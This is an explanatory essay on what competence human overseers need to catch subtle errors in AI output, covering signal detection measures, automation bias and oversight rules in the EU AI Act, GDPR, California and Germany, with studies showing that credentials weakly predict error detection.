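# What competence a human overseer needs to catch the errors of capable AI systems

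## What does an overseer of an AI system have to be able to do?

A human overseer supervises an AI system and can correct its output, reject it or stop the system. Examples include a radiologist who reviews scans that software has already marked and a recruiter who checks an automated ranking of applicants. Lawmakers rely heavily on overseers. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it requires the organisations that use those systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this division of duties in detail.

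Putting someone in a position to oversee an AI system is easier than equipping them to do it well. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a "gate", where nothing takes effect until the person approves it, from a "switch", where the system runs by default and the person can step in. Someone could hold either position for years without ever noticing an error. Baum and Laux point out that the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use the position. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

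### Four steps, and how to fail at each

Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, while some cancer patients take it daily, and an arthritis patient who takes the weekly dose every day can die. *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases*, a 2020 notice from the UK medicines regulator, cites 11 reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing since 2006. Swissmedic's *Oral methotrexate and risk of unintentional overdose due to medication errors* describes a 2023 case in which hospital staff prescribed 20 mg once a day instead of once a week to an 80-year-old man with arthritis after an operation. He came back with a severely inflamed digestive tract and too few blood cells of every kind.

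AI played no part in that case, but suppose a language model drafts the discharge summary for such a patient and writes "methotrexate 20 mg once daily" in the middle of a clear, well-ordered paragraph. This is a subtle error, meaning that the output still looks plausible and only knowledge or deliberate checking will reveal the mistake. The overseer has to suspect the error, verify it, judge whether it matters and act on it.

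An overseer who does not know that the drug is taken weekly has no reason to question "once daily", which is a common instruction on prescriptions. Even one who knows this may skim past the line at the end of a shift.

An overseer who suspects an error then has to verify it, and the check itself can mislead. They might look up methotrexate, find a cancer regimen with daily doses and feel reassured, or compare the summary with the same letter from which the model copied the mistake. They need to check the summary against the original prescription and the diagnosis, but some overseers will have no access to them.

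An overseer also has to judge whether the error matters. A person who has confirmed the discrepancy can still assume it is a slip that the pharmacy will correct. But an overseer who treats every misplaced comma as a hazard will spend too much time on trivial errors.

Finally, the overseer has to correct the line or stop the summary from going out. An overseer who knows about the error can still fail here if the software locks the text after sign-off or if their comment goes to an inbox that nobody opens.

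*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Separating suspicion from verification is useful because noticing a possible error depends mostly on what the overseer already knows, while verifying it depends on time and access to sources.

### Credential, experience, knowledge, detection

The word "qualified" can mean several things. A credential is a formal qualification, such as a degree or licence, that a person receives before doing any checking. Experience is time spent doing the work. Subject knowledge is what the person knows about the subject. Detection ability is the person's measured ability to find a given kind of error in a given kind of output.

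The methotrexate line shows that holding a licence, knowing the dosing schedule and noticing the error are different things. An orthopaedic surgeon with a licence and thirty years of practice may never have prescribed the drug for arthritis. A patient who has taken it every Tuesday for ten years has no licence but would probably spot the error at once. A rheumatologist who could recite the schedule if asked might still miss the error when reading the line.

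An experiment with medical students suggests how wide the last gap can be. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 students in the final two years of their degree prescribed medicines in nine simulated cases. The researchers planted one error in each case, a medicine that was clearly unsafe for that patient. The software included a standard drug reference, and in some cases the researchers told the students that the software would not check for errors and that they should use the reference. In those cases the students missed 49.1% of the planted errors. Ignorance may explain part of this, since most of the students rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, but they could easily have looked up the information they needed in the software.

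Detection ability also varies with the kind of error. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* draws on 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians about AI-written summaries of patients' records. One summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate", an error that a careful reader with the record open can catch. But the physicians complained more often about missing or confusing information. According to the review *For the record*, omissions may be harder to find because the reader has to recognise what is absent. A person who is good at catching wrong details could still be poor at noticing omissions.

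Some oversight jobs need hardly any subject knowledge. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital where one person monitors the system's technical functions in aggregate. That person is trained in how AI fails but not in medicine, and medical professionals judge the individual outputs.

### The conditions of Sterz and colleagues

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk, and ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. Their answer is that an overseer is effective if and only if the person has all of the following:

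- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects (an overseer with a broken stop button lacks it);
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help;
- self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion can destroy, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders;
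- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risks in question.

Sterz and colleagues illustrate the last condition with a racist overseer of a university admissions system who deliberately overturns high rankings for people of colour. This overseer could fully meet all the other conditions.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of four conditions. They define a competent person as someone who knows what to do to accomplish a task and is able to do it. Competent people are therefore more likely to meet the conditions, and incompetent people are unlikely to, so a fifth condition for competence would largely repeat the others. Of the steps in the overseer's task, suspicion, verification and judgment depend on epistemic access, and action depends on causal power. A lapse of self-control or a bad motive can undermine any of these steps.

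Sterz and colleagues list subject expertise as an aid to only two of their conditions for effective oversight, epistemic access and causal power. Training for the overseer's role could in principle help with all of them, including self-control and intentions.

The scheme's obvious weakness is that "sufficient" is vague. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness because different settings call for different amounts of knowledge and power, and they leave open how much effectiveness is enough. That is reasonable for a definition, but a hospital that wants to know whether a particular nurse has sufficient epistemic access will need some way to measure it.

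### Detection rate, false alarm rate and d′

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose to take the measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from background noise. Here the signal is a wrong output. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags as wrong. Either number alone is close to worthless: an overseer who flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, and one who flags nothing never raises a false alarm. The theory combines the two into a single measure of sensitivity:

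d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. So z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(5%) is about −1.64. An overseer who flags the same proportion of wrong outputs as correct ones has a d′ of 0, whatever that proportion is.

Suppose an overseer with a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5% checks 1,000 AI-written summaries, of which 2% are wrong. The overseer catches 12 of the 20 wrong summaries, misses 8, and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 correct ones. About one flag in five is right, and d′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. The 2% error rate is optimistic, since *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for reported rates of invented content in medical summaries.

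If the system improves until only 0.2% of its summaries are wrong and the overseer does not change, it takes 10,000 summaries to find the same number of errors, 20.

| | 2% wrong | 0.2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 12 | 12 |
| Errors missed | 8 | 8 |
| False alarms | 49 | 499 |
| Flags that are right | 12 of 61 (about 1 in 5) | 12 of 511 (about 1 in 43) |
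| d′ | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The overseer is as good as before, but 42 out of 43 flags are now false alarms. Colleagues whose time is wasted this way will be tempted to stop reading the flags. The calculation is also optimistic, because it holds the detection rate at 60%, and people tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

Accuracy alone hides most of this. In the first column, the overseer classifies 943 of the 1,000 summaries correctly, but someone who approved all of them without reading any would get 980 right.

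Reporting both rates also separates skill from caution. If the same overseer flagged outputs on weaker suspicion, d′ could stay at 1.9 while the detection rate rose to 80% and the false alarm rate to nearly 15%. In the first column, that means four more errors caught and over 90 more false alarms. The extra false alarms are probably acceptable when the error is a potentially fatal overdose, but clearly not when it is a misspelt street name. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that studies of AI assistance usually report accuracy and agreement with the machine, and so miss shifts in the threshold at which people decide. Studies also use different labels. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "false alarm" means accepting wrong advice, which is a missed error in the terms used above.

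### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition in psychology, which describes people using the machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation.

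Lyell and colleagues measured both. In some of their cases, the software gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one. Students missed 77.8% of the planted errors in these cases, compared with 49.1% without alerts, and wrongly left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4%. Using the formula above, these pooled figures give a d′ of about 1.5 without alerts and about −1.1 with the bad ones. The negative value means that students were more likely to reject the safe medicine than the dangerous one, so bad alerts made them perform worse than chance.

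In the prescribing experiment, the researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. Much of the automation bias remained despite this warning, though the experiment had no group without the warning and so cannot show how much it helped. This matters for the AI Act, which requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they doubt that awareness is enough.

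### When the system knows more than the overseer

Automation bias is most likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational for people to direct their attention elsewhere. A second difficulty is that developers build many capable systems to outperform human experts, and, as Sterz and colleagues note, those same humans then end up overseeing them.

If an AI system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 98% of the time, an overseer working alone answers them correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two will disagree in about 12% of cases. The system will be right in roughly 84% of those cases, so an overseer who overruled it at every disagreement would lower accuracy from 98% to 90%. Disagreement alone is therefore weak evidence that the system is wrong. The overseer needs a way to check answers that does not depend on knowing them better than the system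 does.

An overseer can sometimes check work that they could not have produced. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives sudoku as its first example, since a puzzle takes a long time to solve and very little to check. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) adds computer code, which a person can run, and mathematical proofs, which a program called Lean can check. Someone who could never have found the proof can rely on the result, provided that the theorem in the file is the one they had in mind. Clicking a web link shows only that the page exists, and the overseer has to read the page to find out whether it supports the claim.

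Checking code can be harder than it looks, because a program can pass every test its overseer thought to run and still fail on an input nobody tried. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike says that people would struggle to evaluate an entire AI-written code base reliably, because it might contain many subtle bugs, but that it is much easier to judge whether a bug is real once something has pointed it out. Checking code can therefore be much easier than writing it when the overseer only has to confirm a suspected bug, but only slightly easier when the overseer has to work out where a bug might be.

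Checking a clinical summary can take about as much work as writing it, because the checker may have to read the full record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI-written summary that wrongly attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. The clinician who caught the error had gone through the full record, which showed that the dose was raised because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and that the repeat blood test had not even taken place.

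There may be no easy way to check a research plan or a prognosis. To find the flaw in a research plan, the overseer has to think of the experiment it leaves out, which takes much the same knowledge as writing a good plan. A prognosis of two years to live takes two years to test, and if the system gave a patient a 30% chance of death, neither that patient's death nor survival proves the estimate wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that for many oversight decisions it will be difficult or impossible to establish what the correct outcome would have been. In such cases, nobody can compute the rate at which an overseer, expert or not, detects errors.

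## What qualifications does the law require of the person who checks an AI system?

The European Union requires the people who oversee AI systems to be competent but does not define competence. California reserves certain medical decisions for licensed professionals, and Germany requires the person who supervises driverless vehicles to have an engineering or technical qualification.

### Competence without a definition: the EU's AI Act

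The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Under *Article 14* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to supply it in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate":

- to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
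- to "remain aware" of automation bias;
- to "correctly interpret" the output;
- to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

These duties concern the product. A provider could largely meet them with good documentation, a clear interface and a working stop button, whoever the deployer assigns as overseer. The duties are also better suited to catching malfunctions than subtle errors. Suppose a recruitment tool gives a good welder a low score because her certificate comes from abroad. The tool is running normally and nothing on the screen looks wrong, so to catch the error the overseer has to know what the foreign certificate qualifies her to do.

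According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The AI Act defines AI literacy but not competence. Recital 91, part of the explanatory preamble, describes the necessary competence as "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy" but does not mention knowledge of the subject. An employer could appoint a personnel manager with twenty years' experience or a new graduate with half a day's training, and Article 26 does not state how an inspector should decide whether either is competent enough.

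The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until "at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer caught 60% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, 16% of false matches would get past both (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40% for one reviewer. More correct matches would also be rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejected 5% of them, nearly 10% would be rejected by at least one. In practice, two people looking at the same blurred face will often make the same mistake, so the real gain is probably smaller. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration,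 border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

Article 4 covers the AI literacy of everyone who operates or uses AI on an organisation's behalf. It originally obliged providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this to a duty to "support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, organisations need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

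*AI literacy*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that Article 4 requires no standardised training, outside certificate or AI officer. The regulator still recommends that organisations keep records of what they do, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. Such records would show that an overseer attended a course, but not whether they can find errors.

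The softer Article 4 does not cancel the duty to appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems. The law firms' summaries of the Omnibus, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), list no change to that duty. But Article 4 already applies, while the duty to appoint competent overseers does not. Articles 14 and 26 were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus postponed them:

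- to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education and law enforcement;
- to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a ranking tool bought in 2026 without ever having to appoint a competent overseer under the Act. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

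The Omnibus also moves AI in machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and the Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that these requirements must reflect. The list includes Article 14, so manufacturers will have to design industrial robots that people can oversee. It leaves out Article 26, so any duty on a factory to choose a competent overseer would have to come from another law, such as workplace safety law.

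### Human review under the GDPR

Under EU data protection law, whether a decision counts as solely automated depends partly on the competence of the person who reviews it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can avoid this restriction by having a person make the decision, so data protection authorities had to determine how much that person must contribute.

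The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) require the review to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. If a bank employee routinely signs whatever refusal the software produces, the decision still counts as solely automated, even if the employee has a banking diploma.

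The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach in the 2023 SCHUFA case. It held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The court looked at how much the score influenced the outcome rather than at whether a person was involved.

This makes the GDPR standard harder to satisfy with a job title alone. It is still a poor measure of skill, because an employee who overturned every tenth refusal at random would change many decisions but have a d′ of 0, meaning no ability to tell wrong refusals from correct ones. The standard may also change, since the EU institutions were still negotiating amendments to the GDPR in July 2026, according to White & Case.

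### A professional licence: California

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when a health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. Insurers may use AI, but the AI may not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional may make that decision, and the person must be "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved".

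The second condition matters because an eye surgeon and a cancer specialist can hold the same medical licence, but the eye surgeon may be a poor judge of a chemotherapy request. SB 1120 therefore requires subject knowledge as well as a licence, but it sets no test for that knowledge and does not require evidence that the professional can tell when the software's recommendation is wrong.

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to make reasonable efforts to protect the independent judgment of licensed clinicians who use decision-support software. It also bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licence holders. Azra Bihorac's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) compares AB 1979 with other bills about AI and clinical judgment that Newsom decided on that month.

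Newsom vetoed SB 903, which would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. In his veto message, he objected that the bill's restrictions were too broad, including a requirement for direct approval of routine screening decisions.

AB 2575, which Newsom also vetoed, would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding the software and limited the use of a clinician's failure to override it as a defence against liability. Newsom objected that the anti-retaliation rules would make the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond that office's expertise. He did not discuss the liability provision in his veto message.

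California has strengthened the clinician's right to decide without adding protections for clinicians who use it. A doctor whose hospital resents frequent overrides of an expensive system has to rely on existing employment and professional law for protection. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the licence gives the doctor formal authority, but causal power also depends on whether the doctor can use that authority without reprisal.

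### A technical degree: Germany's driverless vehicles

The AI Act's articles on oversight do not apply directly to AI safety components in cars, which come under separate EU rules on vehicle approval. Germany has its own regulation for driverless vehicles, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, or AFGBV (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022). The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that operates it, must act as technical supervisor or appoint one. The supervisor can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve a manoeuvre when the vehicle cannot resolve a situation by itself.

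Under section 14(1), in the version that incorporates amendments of May 2026, a technical supervisor is "geeignet" (suitable) only if the person:

- has a degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering;
- has successfully completed the manufacturer's training on the vehicle;
- holds a driving licence for that class of vehicle;
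- is reliable, which the authority judges from a criminal record certificate and extracts from two official registers of drivers.

A candidate with more than three penalty points cannot qualify. The authority may approve an operating area only if the keeper meets the staffing requirements, and must revoke the approval if the keeper stops meeting them. The keeper must also report staff changes without delay.

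Operators can reasonably object that most of this work does not need an engineer. Deciding whether a stopped shuttle may drive round a parked van takes attention and a good sense of traffic, which a degree in aerospace engineering does not teach. In the current text, section 14(2) largely meets this objection by letting the supervisor use supporting staff without a degree, provided they have at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor vehicle sector. These staff must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes dealing with simulated malfunctions. Those who drive the vehicle manually or approve manoeuvres also need a driving licence. Section 14 sets no limit on how many such staff one supervisor may use, so an operator could staff most of a control room without engineers.

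The AFGBV requires a yearly practical test for the supporting staff, but it specifies only that the engineer in charge must successfully complete the manufacturer's training.

### What the rules measure

The table sorts the requirements by the four meanings of "qualified": credential, experience, subject knowledge and detection ability.

| Rule | Credential | Experience | Knowledge or training | Test of detection ability |
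|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | None specified | None specified | "Necessary competence" and training | None |
| GDPR guidelines on Article 22 | None specified | None specified | Competence to change the decision | None |
| California, SB 1120 | Health professional's licence | None specified | Competence in the specific clinical issues | None |
| AFGBV, section 14(1), supervisor | Engineering or technical qualification, driving licence | None specified | Manufacturer's training | None specified |
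| AFGBV, section 14(2), supporting staff | Driving licence for some tasks | Three years | Manufacturer's training every year | Practical test with simulated malfunctions |

Only the test for supporting staff comes close to measuring whether someone can do the job. The regulation requires these staff to deal with a malfunction, but someone could do that without being able to notice one that nobody has pointed out. It sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms.

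### The case for requiring credentials

Credentials are practical because an authority can check them before anything goes wrong. A German official, for example, can look at an engineering certificate before the first driverless bus leaves the depot. To measure what share of errors the same engineer catches, someone would have to collect wrong outputs, establish the right answers, run a test, and probably repeat it whenever the software changed. That may be unrealistic for a small regulator or a town with two driverless shuttles.

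Credentials also tie the decision to a person who has something to lose. A medical board can suspend a doctor's licence and a patient can sue the doctor, while an anonymous reviewer at an insurer risks much less. Software cannot be disciplined in this way. In November 2026, the AMA, the main association of US physicians, published an article on its new AI policy titled *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. The threat of discipline could help with two of the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, self-control and fitting intentions, because it gives the overseer a personal reason to read carefully.

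That argument works only if the overseer has a fair chance of catching the error. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A doctor with thirty seconds per case and no access to the full record could easily end up in that position. Holding the doctor liable would then give the hospital someone to blame without making the patient much safer.

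The best argument for credentials is probably that they ensure a minimum knowledge of a wide range of errors. A pharmacist has studied hundreds of medicines, including methotrexate, so has at least some chance of finding "once daily" suspicious. Professional education may also help with mistakes that the designers of a planted-error test didn't think of. This is a good reason to exclude people with no relevant knowledge, but a much weaker reason to assume that everyone else can do the job. The final-year medical students who missed about half of the planted prescribing errors had almost qualified.

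Licensed professionals may also barely look at the cases they approve. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) described how software at the US health insurer Cigna flagged claims and the company's licensed doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The software was a fairly simple matching program rather than a modern AI system, but the safeguard would have the same weakness with either, because no credential can make up for a review that lasts about a second.

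### Green's critique

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, others emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume an ability that nobody has demonstrated. The research the paper reviews suggests that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect.

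According to Green, such policies can also do harm. If an agency can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who checks its output, it may adopt a system it would otherwise have had to reject. When the system fails, the official is easy to blame. Green therefore wants agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the system. The public could then review and challenge that justification.

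Under a credential rule, the agency shows that the overseer has the right certificate, and the law presumes, until something goes wrong, that the oversight works. Green's proposal would instead require the agency to show beforehand that the oversight works.

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires the deployer to choose an overseer who has the necessary competence, so on a fair reading, an employer who appoints someone unable to do the job would be breaking the law. But somebody has to be able to tell whether the overseer is competent, and as long as the Act neither defines competence nor provides a method for showing it, the deployer's own judgment will usually be the only evidence. AI-literacy training does not solve the problem either, since physicians who have had it can still follow wrong AI advice.

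A better reply to Green's evidence is that although people often perform badly as overseers, some may do it well, and training and better working conditions might help. Even a weak overseer might catch, say, 30% of dangerous errors, so it would be a mistake to remove them without asking what replaces them. But this defence needs measurements that Green says are missing. Without them, nobody knows whether the overseer catches 30% of dangerous errors or 3%, or whether the overseer's own mistakes cancel out the benefit.

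### Can harmonised standards fill the gap?

The main defence of the AI Act's open wording is that lawmakers meant others to supply the detail. EU product laws often state what a product must achieve and leave the technical specifications to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a product that complies with such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements once the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. An authority that disagrees must then prove that the product does not meet them.

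The approach makes sense because a definition of competence that suits someone checking border-control matches would be of little use for someone checking job applications. A standard is also easier to revise than an act of parliament when the technology changes.

But the standards are late. CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards organisations, announced exceptional measures in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that key standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. CADE Project's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several were expected only by April 2027. Orrick notes that problems with standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

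The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, reached public consultation in August 2026, and the consultation closed on 7 October. Its table of contents, which the German standards institute DIN published in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists awareness of automation bias, testing for automation bias and training material for overseers. The testing clause could be important because it might require providers to find out how people behave when the system is wrong. However, the only heading that mentions competency concerns people who review matches from remote biometric identification systems, and that clause shares a page with parts of two others. After the standards organisations adopt a final text, the Commission must still assess it before the standard can create a presumption of conformity.

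A finished standard would also help the deployer less than the defence suggests. The presumption in Article 40 of the AI Act covers the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, but not the deployer's duty under Article 26 to choose a competent person. DIN also describes the draft as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A provider could follow the standard fully and still sell its system to an employer who assigns oversight to someone who lacks the necessary competence.

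Deployers are more likely to get help from Commission guidelines. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, and member states to take them into account when they lay down penalties. European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on the obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk systems among the Commission's plans for 2026. Guidelines are not binding law, but they could at least state what evidence of competence an authority will expect.

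*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests, from simple checklists to expensive empirical evaluations of whether oversight works. For a hospital, a checklist might mean confirming that the overseer has a medical licence and has taken a course on the software. An empirical evaluation might mean inserting known errors into the software's output and counting how many the overseer finds. The wording of Article 26(2) is compatible with both, and a deployer with a choice will usually prefer the checklist.

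## Do credentials predict who catches errors in human work?

Requiring only a licence makes sense if licensed people reliably notice errors. Studies of medical publishing, software and hospital care, none involving AI, have found that qualified people miss many errors, and that job titles and years of work only weakly predict who misses the fewest. Examination scores are a better predictor, at least of how well doctors' patients do.

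### Planted errors in medical papers

Before a medical journal publishes a study, it usually asks other researchers, called peer reviewers, to look for flaws. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent the papers out one at a time. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. They most often found biased randomisation, in which supposedly random assignment to groups is not random. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper spotted this error, compared with under 40% of those who did not.

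Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor at Oxford, objects that such tests can make a busy reviewer look careless. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls reviewing a paper with eight planted errors for an earlier *BMJ* test. She listed three fatal flaws, offered a fuller list if the editors wanted one, and never heard back. A reviewer who stops at three flaws because they are enough to reject the paper may well have been able to find the rest.

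Schroter and colleagues accept that this could have happened in their trial too. But it cannot explain why about a quarter of the untrained reviewers of the second paper did not recommend rejecting it, although the paper contained nine major errors.

The trial also tested training. One group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-study package, and a control group received neither. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that, on average, the self-study group found 3.14 major errors in the second paper and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 in the control group. By the third paper, about six months after the training, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*,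 a review of the evidence up to April 2022, includes only one trial that measured error detection and rates the certainty of that trial's result as low.

Schroter and colleagues knew which reviewers had postgraduate training in epidemiology or statistics and used this to make the three groups comparable. But in their 2004 report, they did not compare the errors found by reviewers with and without that training. The trial therefore shows that a leading journal's reviewers miss most errors, but not whether less qualified people would have missed more. All three papers contained planted errors, so the trial gives no false alarm rate, and without one nobody can calculate d′.

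### Security flaws in code

In a 2013 study, researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. No developer found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate or effective.

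Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, as one would expect if they differed in how readily they reported a problem as well as in skill.

The sample was only 30 people, though. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience.

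Reviewers can be much more likely to catch an error when they are looking for that kind of error. In *Less is More* (2022), developers reviewed code containing two vulnerabilities. Among those given no special instructions, 3% found one and 21% found the other. Among the 117 told to focus on security, some of whom were also given a checklist, the figures were about 46% and 62%. One participant who missed a vulnerability said they had been concentrating on the code's structure and readability. An employer who looked only at that person's CV could wrongly conclude that they did not know enough about security.

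Experience may still help if it exposes people to many kinds of flaws. Votipka studied how people search for vulnerabilities and observed that experts and non-experts follow the same process but differ in the variety of security problems they have met. If that variety matters, ten years on one payment system could be less useful than three years on a dozen products.

### Rank, publications and reputation

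In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues used a published report on a heart treatment that already contained 39 discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements or numbers that could not both be true. In one table, patients' oxygen uptake went from 1546 to 1539 millilitres per minute, a change of −7, but the table gave the change as −29.3. The researchers asked 260 people to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures. Half were medical students, and 9% were consultants or professors.

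The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of the readers found none. Those who were not medical students did better than the students, but the median number found was zero in both groups. The number of papers a reader had published had a correlation of 0.13 with the number of discrepancies they found, so it accounted for less than 2% of the variation between readers. Time spent on the task was a slightly better predictor, with a correlation of 0.22.

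A first-year student can subtract 1546 from 1539 as well as a professor can, so a lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain why readers missed that error. Many readers apparently weren't doing the task. When Cole and colleagues asked afterwards, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both main tables.

Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied 306 reviewers at a leading emergency medicine journal, whose editors had rated 2,856 of their reviews from 1 to 5. Academic rank, formal training in statistics or critical appraisal, and having led a funded research project did not predict better reviews. Reviewers who worked at university-run hospitals or had finished their training less than ten years earlier did somewhat better.

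Even using all these characteristics combined, the researchers' model could barely distinguish acceptable reviews from unacceptable ones. Its "area under the curve" was 0.52, which means that it would rank a randomly chosen acceptable review above a randomly chosen unacceptable one 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, the editors were rating overall quality rather than counting errors, so a thoughtful and well-organised review could have earned a 4 despite missing a fatal flaw.

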